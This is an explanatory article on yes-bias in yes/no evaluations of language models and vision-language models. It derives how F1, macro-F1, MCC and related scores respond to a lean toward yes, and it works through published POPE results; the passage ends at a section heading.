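# Yes-bias in yes/no evaluations of language models: how high recall can hide weak rejection of false claims

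## Yes/no tests and the scores computed from them

A yes/no evaluation asks a language model yes-or-no questions and compares its answers with the correct ones. A model has a yes-bias if it answers yes more often than yes is correct, and a no-bias if it answers yes less often. Suppose an evaluator collects 200 factual claims, 100 true and 100 false, and asks two models whether each claim is true. Model A accepts 95 of the true claims and rejects 55 of the false ones. Model B accepts 75 of the true claims and rejects 75 of the false ones. Both models answer 150 of the 200 questions correctly, but they behave quite differently, and some of the scores that evaluators report most often make A look better.

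### Why evaluators ask yes/no questions

Besides asking about facts about the world, an evaluator may ask whether a document supports a sentence, whether a picture contains a chair, or whether another model's answer should pass. A positive case is a question whose correct answer is yes, and a negative case is one whose correct answer is no. The word "positive" can mislead, since "Is this claim false?" is a positive case when the claim is false. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) avoids the term for this reason and refers instead to accuracy on yes questions and on no questions.

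Much of the format's appeal is that scoring takes very little work. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026), a fixed rule extracts the final true/false verdict from a model's output, with a language model as a fallback when the rule finds no clear verdict or finds several. Open answers in the same study took much more work to score, because a correct answer may share few words with the reference answer. Three language models each read the question, the reference and the response, and the majority decided. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, likewise chose yes/no questions about pictures partly to avoid the hand-written rules needed to score free descriptions.

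The format also lets the evaluator choose exactly which claims a model must accept or reject, including false ones that the model might never have produced unprompted. Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Yin and Yang* that "What is the man playing?" requires the model to come up with tennis, whereas "Is the man playing tennis?" gives it the whole claim to check.

With only two possible answers, however, a model can score well without knowing the answers. Zhang and colleagues found that answering yes to every yes/no question in a well-known set of questions about photographs was right 68% of the time. A neural network that read the questions but never saw the pictures got more than 78% right. To fix this, they worked with clip-art scenes and had people alter a scene until the answer to the same question flipped, so that nearly every question had one scene where the answer was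 yes and another where it was no.

A test can also have more false statements than true ones. In the true/false classroom polls examined in *An Audit of Measurement Quality and Answer Bias* (2026), a student who always answered "False" would score 54.6%. The actual average was 69.8%, about 15 points higher. Comparing that average with coin-flipping instead would overstate the margin as about 20 points.

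Evaluators often use a balanced set, with as many positive as negative cases. A model that always gives the same answer then gets exactly 50% accuracy, and a score above 50% by more than chance would explain means that the answers depend in some way on the questions. Balancing the set safeguards only accuracy. A model that answers yes to everything still accepts every true claim, so it gets perfect recall, which measures only the share of true claims accepted.

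### Four outcomes and six scores

A claim is either true or false and the answer is either yes or no, so there are four possible outcomes. *Evaluation* (Powers, 2020) builds all the usual scores from a table that counts these outcomes, often called a confusion matrix. The counts for the two models are as follows.

| Claim | Model's answer | Name of the outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
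| True | Yes | True positive (TP) | 95 | 75 |
| True | No | False negative (FN) | 5 | 25 |
| False | Yes | False positive (FP) | 45 | 25 |
| False | No | True negative (TN) | 55 | 75 |

Recall is the share of positive cases that the model answers yes to, TP / (TP + FN). It is also called the true positive rate or, in medical research, sensitivity. Specificity, or the true negative rate, is the share of negative cases (false claims) that the model rejects, TN / (TN + FP). Each score uses only the positive or only the negative cases.

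Precision is the share of yes answers that are correct, TP / (TP + FP). Its denominator is the number of yes answers, so it grows as the model answers yes more often. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which simplifies to 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). A harmonic mean is closer to the smaller of its two inputs than an ordinary average is. For example, Model A's precision and recall average 81.4%, while its F1 is 79.2%.

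Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, here (TP + TN) / 200. The yes-rate is the share of all questions answered yes, correctly or not, here (TP + FP) / 200. Powers calls the yes-rate the "bias" of a model, which can be confusing because a yes-rate of 50% on a balanced set doesn't show bias in the ordinary sense.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95 / 100 = 95% | 75 / 100 = 75% |
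| Specificity | 55 / 100 = 55% | 75 / 100 = 75% |
| Precision | 95 / 140 = 67.9% | 75 / 100 = 75% |
| F1 | 190 / 240 = 79.2% | 150 / 200 = 75% |
| Accuracy | 150 / 200 = 75% | 150 / 200 = 75% |
| Yes-rate | 140 / 200 = 70% | 100 / 200 = 50% |

On an unbalanced set, a model can raise its accuracy by favouring whichever answer is more often correct, so many evaluators prefer balanced accuracy, the mean of recall and specificity. The two measures are equal on a balanced set, as *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) notes, so models A and B both score 75% on either. *VerifierBench* (2026), a test of programs that pass or fail AI agents' work, rescales balanced accuracy by adding recall to specificity and subtracting 100. On this scale, a grader that always gives the same verdict scores 0, a perfect grader scores 100, and models A and B would both score 50.

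### Equal accuracy, unequal errors

Model A scores 20 points higher than Model B on recall and about 4 points higher on F1, and their accuracy is equal. But A accepts 45 of the 100 false claims, while B accepts 25. A reader who sees only recall, F1 and accuracy would have good reason to choose A and would not see that it accepts nearly twice as many false claims. Precision shows less of the difference than specificity does, with A trailing by 7 points on precision and 20 on specificity.

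A is not the worse model for every purpose. Both models make 50 errors. A rejects 5 true claims and accepts 45 false ones, while B makes 25 errors of each kind. Someone who wants a first pass over many claims, with a person checking whatever the model accepts, may sensibly prefer A. But A's 95% recall does not by itself show that it can tell true claims from false ones.

Recall depends only on the positive cases, so A's recall would still be 95% if the 100 false claims were removed from the test. A program that always prints "yes" has a recall of 100%. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) asked seven models whether court opinions supported 3,396 short legal claims, with "supported", "refuted" and "not found" as the possible verdicts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash both had a recall of 1.00, to two decimals, on the supported claims. But Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly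 accepted 10.0% of the remaining claims, nearly three times the 3.5% that Gemini 3 Flash accepted.

Precision is the share of a model's yes answers that are correct. A false claim enters the calculation only if the model accepts it, so the 55 false claims that A rejects are left out. Precision therefore doesn't cover the negative cases in the way that recall covers the positive ones. Li and colleagues mistakenly describe the two scores as, roughly, the rates of correct answers on the two kinds of question.

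F1 also leaves out true negatives. Powers traces recall, precision and F1 to information retrieval, the study of document search, and objects that the number of true negatives can change freely without affecting F1. If 1,000 absurd claims were added to the example test and Model A rejected them all, its specificity would rise from 55% to 95.9%, but its F1 would stay at 79.2%. In a test of fixed size, F1 does partly reflect weak rejection, because each false claim that a model fails to reject becomes a false positive and lowers F1. In the example, however, these false positives don't lower A's F1 below B's.

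Which model has the higher F1 depends on which class counts as positive, and Collot and colleagues stress that this choice is a convention. Suppose the evaluator had asked the models to flag false claims, and every verdict stayed the same. A would then have a recall of 55%, a precision of 91.7% and an F1 of 68.8%, while B would keep 75% on all three and so lead on F1. Macro-F1 averages the two versions of F1. The relabelling only swaps recall and specificity, which is one reason to report them as a pair. Together with the share of positive cases, they determine every other score in the table, whereas any single number must lose some of the information in the four counts, as Opitz (2024) observes in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*.

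### What a wrong yes costs

Fact checking, grading and safety screening all depend on a model's ability to reject unsupported claims, wrong answers and messages that break the rules. A model that seldom rejects them provides little protection, however many valid items it approves. In Demir and Canbaz's legal test, Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, had an overall accuracy of 81% and a recall of 89% on supported claims, but it also accepted 48.8% of the claims that had no support in the cited opinion. A lawyer would most want a checker to catch these claims, since they sound right and have a real citation.

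The relative harm of a wrong yes and a wrong no depends on the use, and builders of claim checkers disagree about it. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) argues that rejecting a supported claim leads to a retry or a hedge, while approving an unsupported one sends the user a fabrication marked as verified. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, worry more about marking a true statement false, which they argue wastes an expert's time and teaches people to ignore the checker. Their system counts evidence against a claim only when two models agree on it, and they accept that it catches fewer unsupported claims as a result. Two commercial models they tested individually came fairly close to Model A's profile, accepting about 89% of supported claims and catching about 67% of unsupported ones.

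Do Rosario and Atef also found the same puzzle in two real systems. They gave 495 claims with human labels to Jev, a commercial model that returns a verdict and a probability but writes no text, and to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The claims came from LLM-AggreFact, a public collection of 11 datasets for checking claims against documents. Averaged over the datasets, balanced accuracy was 73.3% for Jev and 73.8% for Astra, a difference well within the noise. But Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims and Astra 14.1%, a gap too large to attribute to chance. Their counts imply that the model that accepted more unsupported claims again scored higher on both recall (about 82% for Jev against 73% for Astra) and F1 (about 83% against 80%).

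Jev's answers don't show a yes-bias. It called 58.4% of the 495 claims supported, very close to the true share of 60%. Astra called only 49.7% supported, a marked lean towards no. A model can accept false claims at a higher rate than another model without having a yes-bias, so testing for one requires comparing the model's yes-rate with the true share of positive cases.

Some older checkers also lean toward yes, and others toward no. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) compared checkers on an earlier portion of the same collection, divided into 14 datasets, and reported that specificity was more than 10 points below recall on 9 of them. On one dataset, built from experts' questions, GPT-4 Turbo had a recall of 68% and a specificity of 53%. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a much smaller model made for claim checking, had nearly the reverse scores, and the two models had the same balanced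 accuracy.

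## How F1, macro-F1 and accuracy respond to too many yes answers

On a balanced set, a model's accuracy, a, and its half-gap, d, fully describe its results. The half-gap is recall minus specificity, divided by two. Model A has a recall of 95% and a specificity of 55%, so its half-gap is 0.20. Model B has 75% on both, so its half-gap is 0. Writing each score in terms of a and d shows how the score changes when a model says yes more often but gets the same number of questions right.

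### Accuracy and lean as separate quantities

On a balanced set, accuracy (a) is the mean of recall (r) and specificity (s). If d is half the difference r − s, then r = a + d and s = a − d. The model answers yes to a share r of the positive cases and a share 1 − s of the negative cases. Each group is half of the set, so the yes-rate is (r + 1 − s)/2, which equals ½ + d. So d is positive when the model has a yes-bias and negative when it has a no-bias.

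Accuracy limits how large the lean can be, because neither recall nor specificity can exceed 100%. At 75% accuracy, d can be at most 0.25, which gives 100% recall and 50% specificity.

*The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* (Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman, 2021) describes unprepared students who sit a yes/no exam, copy some of the correct answers and guess the rest. If a student copies half of the answers on a balanced exam and tosses a coin for the others, she can expect to get 75% of the positive cases and 75% of the negative cases right, like Model B. If she instead guesses yes nine times out of ten, she can expect 95% and 55%, like Model A. If she always guesses yes, she can expect 100% and 50%. Her expected accuracy is 75% in all three cases, because on a balanced exam any way of guessing is right half the time on average.

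### F1 rises with yes-bias

Suppose the set has n positive and n negative cases. The model then has rn true positives, (1 − r)n false negatives and (1 − s)n false positives. Putting these into F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) and cancelling n gives

F1 = 2r / (2 + r − s).

Since r = a + d and r − s = 2d, this becomes

F1 = 2(a + d) / (2 + 2d) = (a + d) / (1 + d).

The same expression equals 1 − (1 − a)/(1 + d), where 1 − a is the error rate. A larger d makes the fraction smaller, so at any fixed accuracy below 100%, F1 rises as the model leans further towards yes. At 75% accuracy, F1 is 75% with no lean, 79.2% for Model A and 80% at the largest possible yes-bias. A bias towards no lowers F1 by more than an equal bias towards yes raises it. With a recall of 50% and a specificity of 100%, accuracy is still 75% but F1 is only 66.7%.

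The increase is large enough to hide a loss of accuracy. A model with 90% recall and 50% specificity has an accuracy of 70%, five points below Model B's, and accepts twice as many false claims. But its F1 is 0.90/1.20, or 75%, the same as Model B's.

On a balanced test, a rule that always answers yes has an accuracy of 50% and a half-gap of 0.50. Its recall is 100%, its precision is 50% and its F1 is (0.50 + 0.50) / 1.50, or 66.7%. *M-ArtAgent* (Liu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026) lists these values for an always-yes baseline on a balanced test of 2,000 pairs of artists, where the task is to decide whether one artist influenced the other. The share of positive cases is this rule's precision, although *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (Powers, 2015) gives it as the F1. A model with no lean has an F1 equal to its accuracy, so any such model with an accuracy below 66.7% gets a lower F1 than the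 always-yes rule.

So far accuracy has stayed fixed, but a real model that says yes more readily may well become less accurate, and its F1 can still rise. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, worked out when this happens. F1 is twice the number of true positives, divided by the number of yes answers plus the number of positive cases. Suppose a claim has a probability p of being true, and the model changes its answer from no to yes. The top of the fraction grows by 2p on average, and the bottom grows by 1. F1 therefore rises if 2p is greater than the current F1, or equivalently if p is greater than half of it.

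The threshold that maximises F1 is half of the highest F1 the model can reach, so it is never above 50%. If the highest reachable F1 is 80%, a model with reliable probabilities should accept every claim it considers at least 40% likely. Accepting the claims between 40% and 50% lowers expected accuracy, because they are more likely false than true. Lipton and Elkan's paper also proves that a model with no information gets its highest expected F1 by answering yes to everything.

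### Macro-F1 falls only slightly

To get the F1 for no, which macro-F1 averages with the F1 for yes, swap recall and specificity. This reverses the sign of d:

F1 for no = (a − d) / (1 − d) = 1 − (1 − a)/(1 − d).

The average of the two is

macro-F1 = 1 − (1 − a)/2 × [1/(1 + d) + 1/(1 − d)].

The terms in square brackets add up to 2/(1 − d²), so

macro-F1 = 1 − (1 − a)/(1 − d²) = (a − d²) / (1 − d²).

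The formula contains only the square of d, so a yes-bias and a no-bias of the same size have the same effect. That effect is small because the square of a small fraction is much smaller than the fraction itself. Model A's 40-point gap between recall and specificity lowers its macro-F1 by only one point, to 74.0%, compared with 75% for Model B. Even the largest possible bias at this accuracy lowers macro-F1 only to 73.3%.

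A lean toward yes lowers macro-F1 less when the model is more accurate. Macro-F1 is below accuracy by (1 − a)d²/(1 − d²), where 1 − a is the error rate. A model with 100% recall and 80% specificity accepts twice as many false claims as one with 90% on both, but its macro-F1 is 89.9%, compared with 90%.

Some evaluators choose macro-F1 to catch one-sided models. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) averages the F1 for present and absent labels because the average penalises a model for doing well on one class at the other's expense. The penalty is easy to miss when a model leans moderately toward one answer on a balanced set. *ARFBench* (2026), a test about software incidents, reports macro-F1 next to accuracy because a model that always picks the most frequent answer can get a macro-F1 of at most 1 divided by the number of possible answers.

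That limit is 50% for yes/no questions. On a balanced set, an always-yes rule scores even lower, with an F1 of 66.7% for yes and 0% for no, which average to a macro-F1 of 33.3%. A low macro-F1 can therefore reveal a model that gives only one answer, but the metric is much less sensitive to the bias of a model like A, which can tell some true claims from false ones and answers yes to the rest.

### Two formulas with the same name

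Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that researchers use two different formulas for macro-F1. They call the mean of the two F1 scores, derived above, "averaged F1". The other formula, "F1 of averages", is the harmonic mean of the average precision and average recall over the two classes.

Model A's precision is 67.9% for its yes answers and 91.7% for its no answers. These average 79.8%, the two recalls average 75%, and the harmonic mean of 79.8% and 75% is 77.3%. Every one of these quantities is 75% for Model B. The two formulas thus rank the models in opposite order:

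| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged F1 | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| F1 of averages | 77.3% | 75.0% |

On a balanced set, average recall equals accuracy, a. Average precision is ½ + (a − ½)/(1 − 4d²), which rises with the size of the lean, d, when accuracy is above 50%. F1 of averages therefore rises with a lean in either direction, while averaged F1 falls.

Opitz and Burst prove that F1 of averages is always at least as high as averaged F1, and that the two are equal only when precision equals recall within each class. The difference can get arbitrarily close to 50 percentage points. In one of their examples, a classifier gives 100 correct answers in each class and makes 10,000 errors in total. If the errors are split evenly between the two directions, both formulas give 2.0%. If all the errors go in one direction, averaged F1 is still 2.0%, but F1 of averages is 50.5%.

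A similar jump can happen on the 200-claim test. An always-yes rule never answers no, so the precision of its no answers is undefined. If the evaluator counts that precision as zero, as Opitz and Burst do, the rule gets 33.3% on both formulas. A rule that correctly rejects one false claim and accepts the other 199 claims has 100% precision on its no answers. Averaged F1 rises to 34.4%, which seems reasonable for one more correct answer, while F1 of averages rises to 60.4%.

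Opitz and Burst recommend averaged F1 and ask researchers at least to state which formula they used. Opitz later found that only 23.8% of 42 overview papers from a series of language-processing competitions gave a formula for their metric. One competing team reported that it had trained and validated its system without knowing that the organisers calculated macro-F1 from averaged precision and recall.

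### Correlation, kappa and the weaker class

Other summary scores also differ in how they compare the two models. Youden's J, which *VerifierBench* reports in percent, is recall plus specificity minus one. On a balanced set it equals 2a − 1, so it is 0.50 for both models. In the exam example, J is the share of answers that the student copied. Chicco and colleagues found in simulations that J recovers this share whatever the proportion of yes answers in the exam or on the student's sheet.

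The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between the correct answers and the model's answers, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. Chicco and colleagues show that it is J multiplied by the square root of π(1 − π) / [y(1 − y)], where π is the share of positive cases and y is the yes-rate. On a balanced set, π is ½ and y is ½ + d, so π(1 − π) is ¼ and y(1 − y) is ¼ − d². This gives

Matthews correlation = J / √(1 − 4d²),

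which matches the balanced version that Guesné, Hanser and colleagues (2024), in *Mind your prevalence!*, derive for models that predict the properties of chemicals. Any lean makes the denominator smaller than 1 and so raises the score of a model that does better than chance. Model A gets 0.50/0.917, or 0.55, and Model B gets 0.50.

This isn't necessarily a defect, because the Matthews correlation also depends on how far a user can trust each answer. A's no answers are right 91.7% of the time, against 75% for B. Its yes answers are less reliable than B's, but by a smaller margin. Reliable no answers matter to a user who discards whatever the model rejects, but a user who relies on what it accepts would not want them to compensate for A's 45 accepted falsehoods.

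Cohen's kappa takes accuracy, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and rescales the result so that a perfect model scores 1. With a yes-rate of y on a balanced set, chance agreement is ½y + ½(1 − y), which is ½ for any y. Kappa is then (a − ½)/½ = 2a − 1, which is just accuracy on a different scale. This is the same as J, so the models also tie at 0.50 on kappa.

B ranks ahead on scores that combine recall and specificity but give more weight to the lower of the two. The harmonic mean of recall and specificity is a − d²/a, and their geometric mean is √(a² − d²). Their minimum is a − |d|, which falls by one point for each point of half-gap. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* reports this minimum as "Floor", along with a signed bias measure equal to 2d.

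The table gives all these scores for models A and B, for the most extreme leans possible at 75% accuracy, and for a rule that always answers yes.

| Score | B | A | Largest yes-bias | Largest no-bias | Always yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 75% | 95% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Specificity | 75% | 55% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| F1 | 75% | 79.2% | 80% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
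| Macro-F1 (averaged F1) | 75% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 33.3% |
| Macro-F1 (F1 of averages) | 75% | 77.3% | 78.9% | 78.9% | 33.3% |
| Matthews correlation | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 by convention |
| J and kappa | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Harmonic mean of recall and specificity | 75% | 69.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0% |
| Minimum of recall and specificity | 75% | 55% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The Matthews correlation of the always-yes rule has to be set by convention because the formula gives zero divided by zero. Model B scores either 75% or 0.50 in every row. Powers points out that this happens whenever the yes-rate equals the true share of positive cases, because precision, recall and F1 are then equal, and so are J, kappa and the Matthews correlation. If a model's published precision and recall differ, its yes-rate did not match the true share of positive cases.

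### Recovering specificity from published scores

Many papers report recall, precision or F1 but not specificity, though a reader can often calculate it. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) explains that only two quantities in the table of outcomes can vary once the test set is fixed. A single score is therefore consistent with many possible tables, but adding a second, different score usually narrows them to one.

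On a balanced set, accuracy (a) and recall (r) give the share of false claims rejected, s = 2a − r. Precision (P) and recall also give it, because P = r/(r + 1 − s) rearranges to s = 1 + r − r/P. The same two scores give the yes-rate, r/(2P), because correct yes answers make up r/2 of all questions and a share P of the yes answers.

| Published scores | Formula on a balanced set | Model A |
|---|---|---|
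| Accuracy and recall | s = 2a − r | 1.50 − 0.95 = 0.55 |
| Precision and recall | s = 1 − r(1 − P)/P | 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 |
| Precision and recall | yes-rate = r/(2P) | 0.95/1.357 = 0.70 |
| F1 and recall | s = 2 + r − 2r/F1 | 2.95 − 2.40 = 0.55 |
| Accuracy and F1 | d = (1 − a)/(1 − F1) − 1 | 1.20 − 1 = 0.20 |
| Accuracy and macro-F1 (M) | d² = (a − M)/(1 − M) | 0.04, so d = 0.20 or −0.20 |

The last row requires averaged F1, and it gives the size of the lean but not its direction. An accuracy of 75% and a macro-F1 of 74.0% fit both Model A and a model with a recall of 55% and a specificity of 95%. If a paper rounds the two scores to whole percentages, 75% and 74%, the model may have almost no lean or nearly the largest one possible.

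Less obvious pairs of scores can also reveal the yes-rate. Liu and colleagues report an F1 of 83.7% and a Matthews correlation of 0.666 for their art-influence system on its balanced test. Solving the two formulas together gives two solutions, one of which is impossible because it would require a recall above 100%. The other implies a recall of about 86%, a specificity of about 80% and a yes-rate of about 53%, which is a slight yes-bias.

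If a share π of the cases is positive, s can be calculated from accuracy and recall as s = (a − πr)/(1 − π), or from precision and recall as s = 1 − [π/(1 − π)] × r(1 − P)/P. The yes-rate is πr/P. To use these formulas, the reader needs to know π and which answer the authors counted as positive.

All these formulas assume that the scores come from a single pool of answers. If an evaluator calculates precision or F1 separately on several subsets and then averages the results, the averages may not fit any single table of outcomes. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, found that averaged scores looked inconsistent only when tested as if they came from one pooled set. If a calculated specificity is below zero or above 100%, either the scores or the assumptions about how they were calculated are wrong. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported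 for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) turns this kind of check into a systematic test that covers 20 common scores.

### When the set is not balanced

Precision on a balanced set can be a poor guide to precision in use, where true claims may be much rarer or more common. For a share π of true claims,

precision = πr / [πr + (1 − π)(1 − s)].

Suppose models A and B each check 1,000 claims, of which 100 are true. A accepts 95 of the true claims and 405 of the 900 false ones, so its precision is 95/500, or 19%. B accepts 75 true and 225 false claims, so its precision is 25%. Both models have the same recall and specificity as on the balanced set, where their precision was 67.9% and 75%. Their precision is lower here because false claims outnumber true ones by nine to one.

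Model A accepts 95% of true claims and 45% of false ones, so it accepts true claims about 2.1 times as often as false ones. Model B accepts them three times as often. A yes from either model multiplies the odds that a claim is true by its own ratio, whatever the starting odds. After a yes from B, even odds become 3 to 1, a 75% probability, and odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9, or 25%.

Even a much better classifier has the same problem when positives are rarer. Baygin and colleagues consider a classifier that is eight times as likely to accept a positive case as a negative one. With recall and specificity held fixed, its precision falls from 88.9% to 0.8% as the share of positives falls from 50% to 0.1%.

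F1 and accuracy also change with the mix of claims:

| Share of true claims | Precision, A and B | F1, A and B | Accuracy, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19.0% and 25.0% | 31.7% and 37.5% | 59% and 75% |
| 50% | 67.9% and 75.0% | 79.2% and 75.0% | 75% and 75% |
| 90% | 95.0% and 96.4% | 95.0% and 84.4% | 91% and 75% |

Model A has the higher F1 only if more than a third of the claims are true. Below that share, Model B scores higher because A's many false positives outweigh its higher recall. Extra yes answers therefore raise F1 on balanced sets at fixed accuracy, but can lower it when few claims are true.

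Collot and colleagues give a real example of two models that flag unsafe answers, on a set where 8.3% of the answers were unsafe. The first had a recall of 76% and a specificity of 85%, and the second had 57% and 92%. Their counts imply F1 scores of about 45% and 47%, so the second model, which flagged fewer answers, came out slightly ahead. On a balanced set, the same recall and specificity would give F1 scores of about 80% and 69%, putting the first model ahead.

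An always-yes rule gets a high F1 when most claims are true. At 90% true claims, its F1 is 94.7%, ten points above Model B's and almost equal to Model A's. Powers reports that developers of language-processing systems commonly raised F1 by replacing statistical methods with similar fixed guesses. For example, the word "water" is a noun roughly 90% of the time, so a system that labels it a noun in every sentence has perfect recall and 90% precision for nouns without analyzing the sentence. Liu and colleagues balanced their test because earlier tests in their field had unequal classes and gave high scores to systems that mostly said yes.

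Accuracy changes linearly with the share of true claims, and Guesné and colleagues note that the slope is recall minus specificity, or 2d. A model with equal recall and specificity, such as B in the table, therefore has the same accuracy on any mix of true and false claims. Model A's accuracy rises four points for every ten-point rise in the share of true claims.

The Matthews correlation and kappa also depend on the share of true claims. With 10% true claims, B now scores higher than A on both the Matthews correlation (0.33 against 0.30) and kappa (0.26 against 0.18), on which they had tied. Guesné and colleagues construct a case in which recall rises from 68% to 71% and specificity from 85% to 89%, yet the Matthews correlation falls from 0.520 to 0.377 because the share of positives rises from 60% to 90%.

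A reader can calculate the expected precision in a new setting from the model's recall, its specificity and an estimate of the share of true claims there. If the original test was balanced, its precision P can replace recall and specificity. Multiplying P/(1 − P) by π/(1 − π), where π is the new share of true claims, gives the new odds that a yes is correct. Opitz describes a similar projection from the recall of each class and warns that it is an idealisation. The projection assumes that the model will accept new true and false claims at the same rates as the old ones, which may not hold if the new claims are about a different subject or the false ones are harder to spot.

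## A worked case: asking image models whether an object is present

Developers of vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text, often test them with POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation). Every question asks whether a picture contains a particular object. Li and colleagues designed the test in 2023 to measure object hallucination, which is when a model reports an object that the picture doesn't show. Published POPE scores usually contain enough information to calculate specificity, and they include cases where the worse model has the higher F1. They also show that a model's bias toward yes or no can change with which absent objects the questions ask about, how the evaluator reads the answers, and errors in the answer key.

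### How the test works

Li and colleagues took 500 photographs from MSCOCO, a collection in which people had marked all objects of 80 types. For each photograph they wrote six questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", three about objects in the photograph and three about absent ones. This gave 1,500 positive and 1,500 negative cases.

The test has three settings, which use the same positive cases and differ only in which absent objects the questions name. The random setting draws from all absent objects. The popular setting uses the objects that are most common in the collection but missing from the picture. The adversarial setting uses the absent objects that most often appear with the ones in the picture, so a snowboarding scene might come with a question about skis.

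The two harder settings are based on what models wrote when asked to describe pictures. On average, about half of the objects that four models wrongly mentioned were among the ten most common in the collection. Li and colleagues used F1 as the main score and also reported accuracy, precision, recall and the yes-rate.

### The first results

The 2023 results are now mainly of historical interest, but they include some of the most extreme yes-biases recorded. The table shows the results for the adversarial setting. The paper doesn't report specificity, which is calculated here as (2 × accuracy) − recall.

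| Model | Yes-rate | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiModal-GPT | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| LLaVA | 99.1% | 99.9% | 1.7% | 50.8% | 67.0% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 98.7% | 99.3% | 2.0% | 50.7% | 66.8% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 66.7% | 83.3% | 49.9% | 66.6% | 71.4% |
| InstructBLIP | 69.0% | 93.3% | 55.4% | 74.4% | 78.5% |

MultiModal-GPT answered yes to all 3,000 questions, so its F1 was exactly that of a rule that always answers yes. LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl did almost the same. Li and colleagues noticed this, called the three models overconfident and pointed out their low accuracy on questions whose answer is no. LLaVA rejected fewer than 2% of the absent objects, but the paper's description suggests that precision measures accuracy on those questions, so a reader could conclude from LLaVA's 50.4% precision that it rejected half of them.

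InstructBLIP was the best of the five models, and its results show how little F1 falls when a model accepts more false claims. Its recall was 93.9% in the random and popular settings and 93.3% in the adversarial one. Across the three settings, its specificity fell by 28 points, from 84% to 69% to 55%, while its F1 fell by only 11 points, from 89.3% to 83.5% to 78.5%.

The paper also argues that POPE is stable because LLaVA's F1 stayed between 66.7% and 68.7% under four wordings of the question. This is weak evidence, because a model that says yes to nearly everything will have an F1 close to 66.7% under any wording. The test should have used a model that gives both answers.

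### A wrong ranking

Li and colleagues also built a version of the test in which a program called SEEM, rather than people, identified the objects in each picture. In the adversarial setting of this version, LLaVA had a higher F1 score than MiniGPT-4.

| Model | Yes-rate | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 99.4% | 99.2% | 0.3% | 49.8% | 66.4% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 52.1% | 64.0% | 59.9% | 61.9% | 62.7% |
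| InstructBLIP | 83.6% | 96.1% | 28.9% | 62.5% | 72.0% |

MiniGPT-4 answered 62% of the questions correctly and showed hardly any yes-bias. LLaVA did no better than chance, yet its F1 is almost four points higher.

InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 differ by less than a point in accuracy but by nine points in F1. InstructBLIP accepted 71% of the absent objects and MiniGPT-4 accepted 40%. Ranked by macro-F1, MiniGPT-4 would come first with about 62%, followed by InstructBLIP with 58% and LLaVA with 34%.

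LLaVA's answers on POPE don't show that it can't recognize what is in a picture. On A-OKVQA, a set of more open questions about pictures, it scored 50.5, compared with 38.7 for MiniGPT-4. Li and colleagues suggest that LLaVA's training on complex visual questions may explain its higher score.

### Harder negative cases

A model can look well balanced when the absent objects are easy to rule out but show a strong yes-bias when they are plausible. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) gives full counts for 17 open-weight models in all three settings. The table compares two of the models, scored with the original labels.

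| | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| **InternVL2.5-26B-MPO** | | | |
| Recall | 95.9% | 95.9% | 95.9% |
| Specificity | 92.9% | 78.7% | 66.3% |
| Yes-rate | 51.5% | 58.6% | 64.8% |
| F1 | 94.5% | 88.3% | 83.5% |
| **PaliGemma2-3B** | | | |
| Recall | 79.7% | 79.7% | 79.7% |
| Specificity | 99.3% | 96.9% | 95.7% |
| Yes-rate | 40.2% | 41.4% | 42.0% |
| F1 | 88.4% | 87.2% | 86.6% |

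Recall is constant because the questions about present objects are the same each time, so the whole change comes from the questions about absent objects. On random objects, InternVL2.5-26B-MPO has almost no bias toward yes or no, but in the adversarial setting it answers yes for a third of the absent objects.

The other models moved in the same direction. Only one of the 17 had a yes-rate above 50% in the random setting, but nine did in the adversarial setting. A yes-bias measured on one set of negative cases may therefore be smaller, larger or absent on another.

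These two models are also a more recent example of the less accurate model having the higher F1. Averaged over the settings, InternVL2.5-26B-MPO has an F1 of 88.8% and an accuracy of 87.6%, while PaliGemma2-3B has an F1 of 87.4% and an accuracy of 88.5%. InternVL2.5-26B-MPO answers yes for 20.7% of absent objects, compared with 2.7% for PaliGemma2-3B.

Even the adversarial setting may be too easy for newer models. *DASH* (2025) introduced DASH-B, a balanced test whose negative cases are pictures that tend to make vision-language models report an absent object. Models that rejected about 96% of absent objects on POPE rejected only about 49% on DASH-B, so high specificity on POPE doesn't guarantee high specificity elsewhere. Because the negative cases were selected to be misleading, the 49% figure doesn't estimate how well these models do on ordinary pictures.

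### How the evaluator reads the answer

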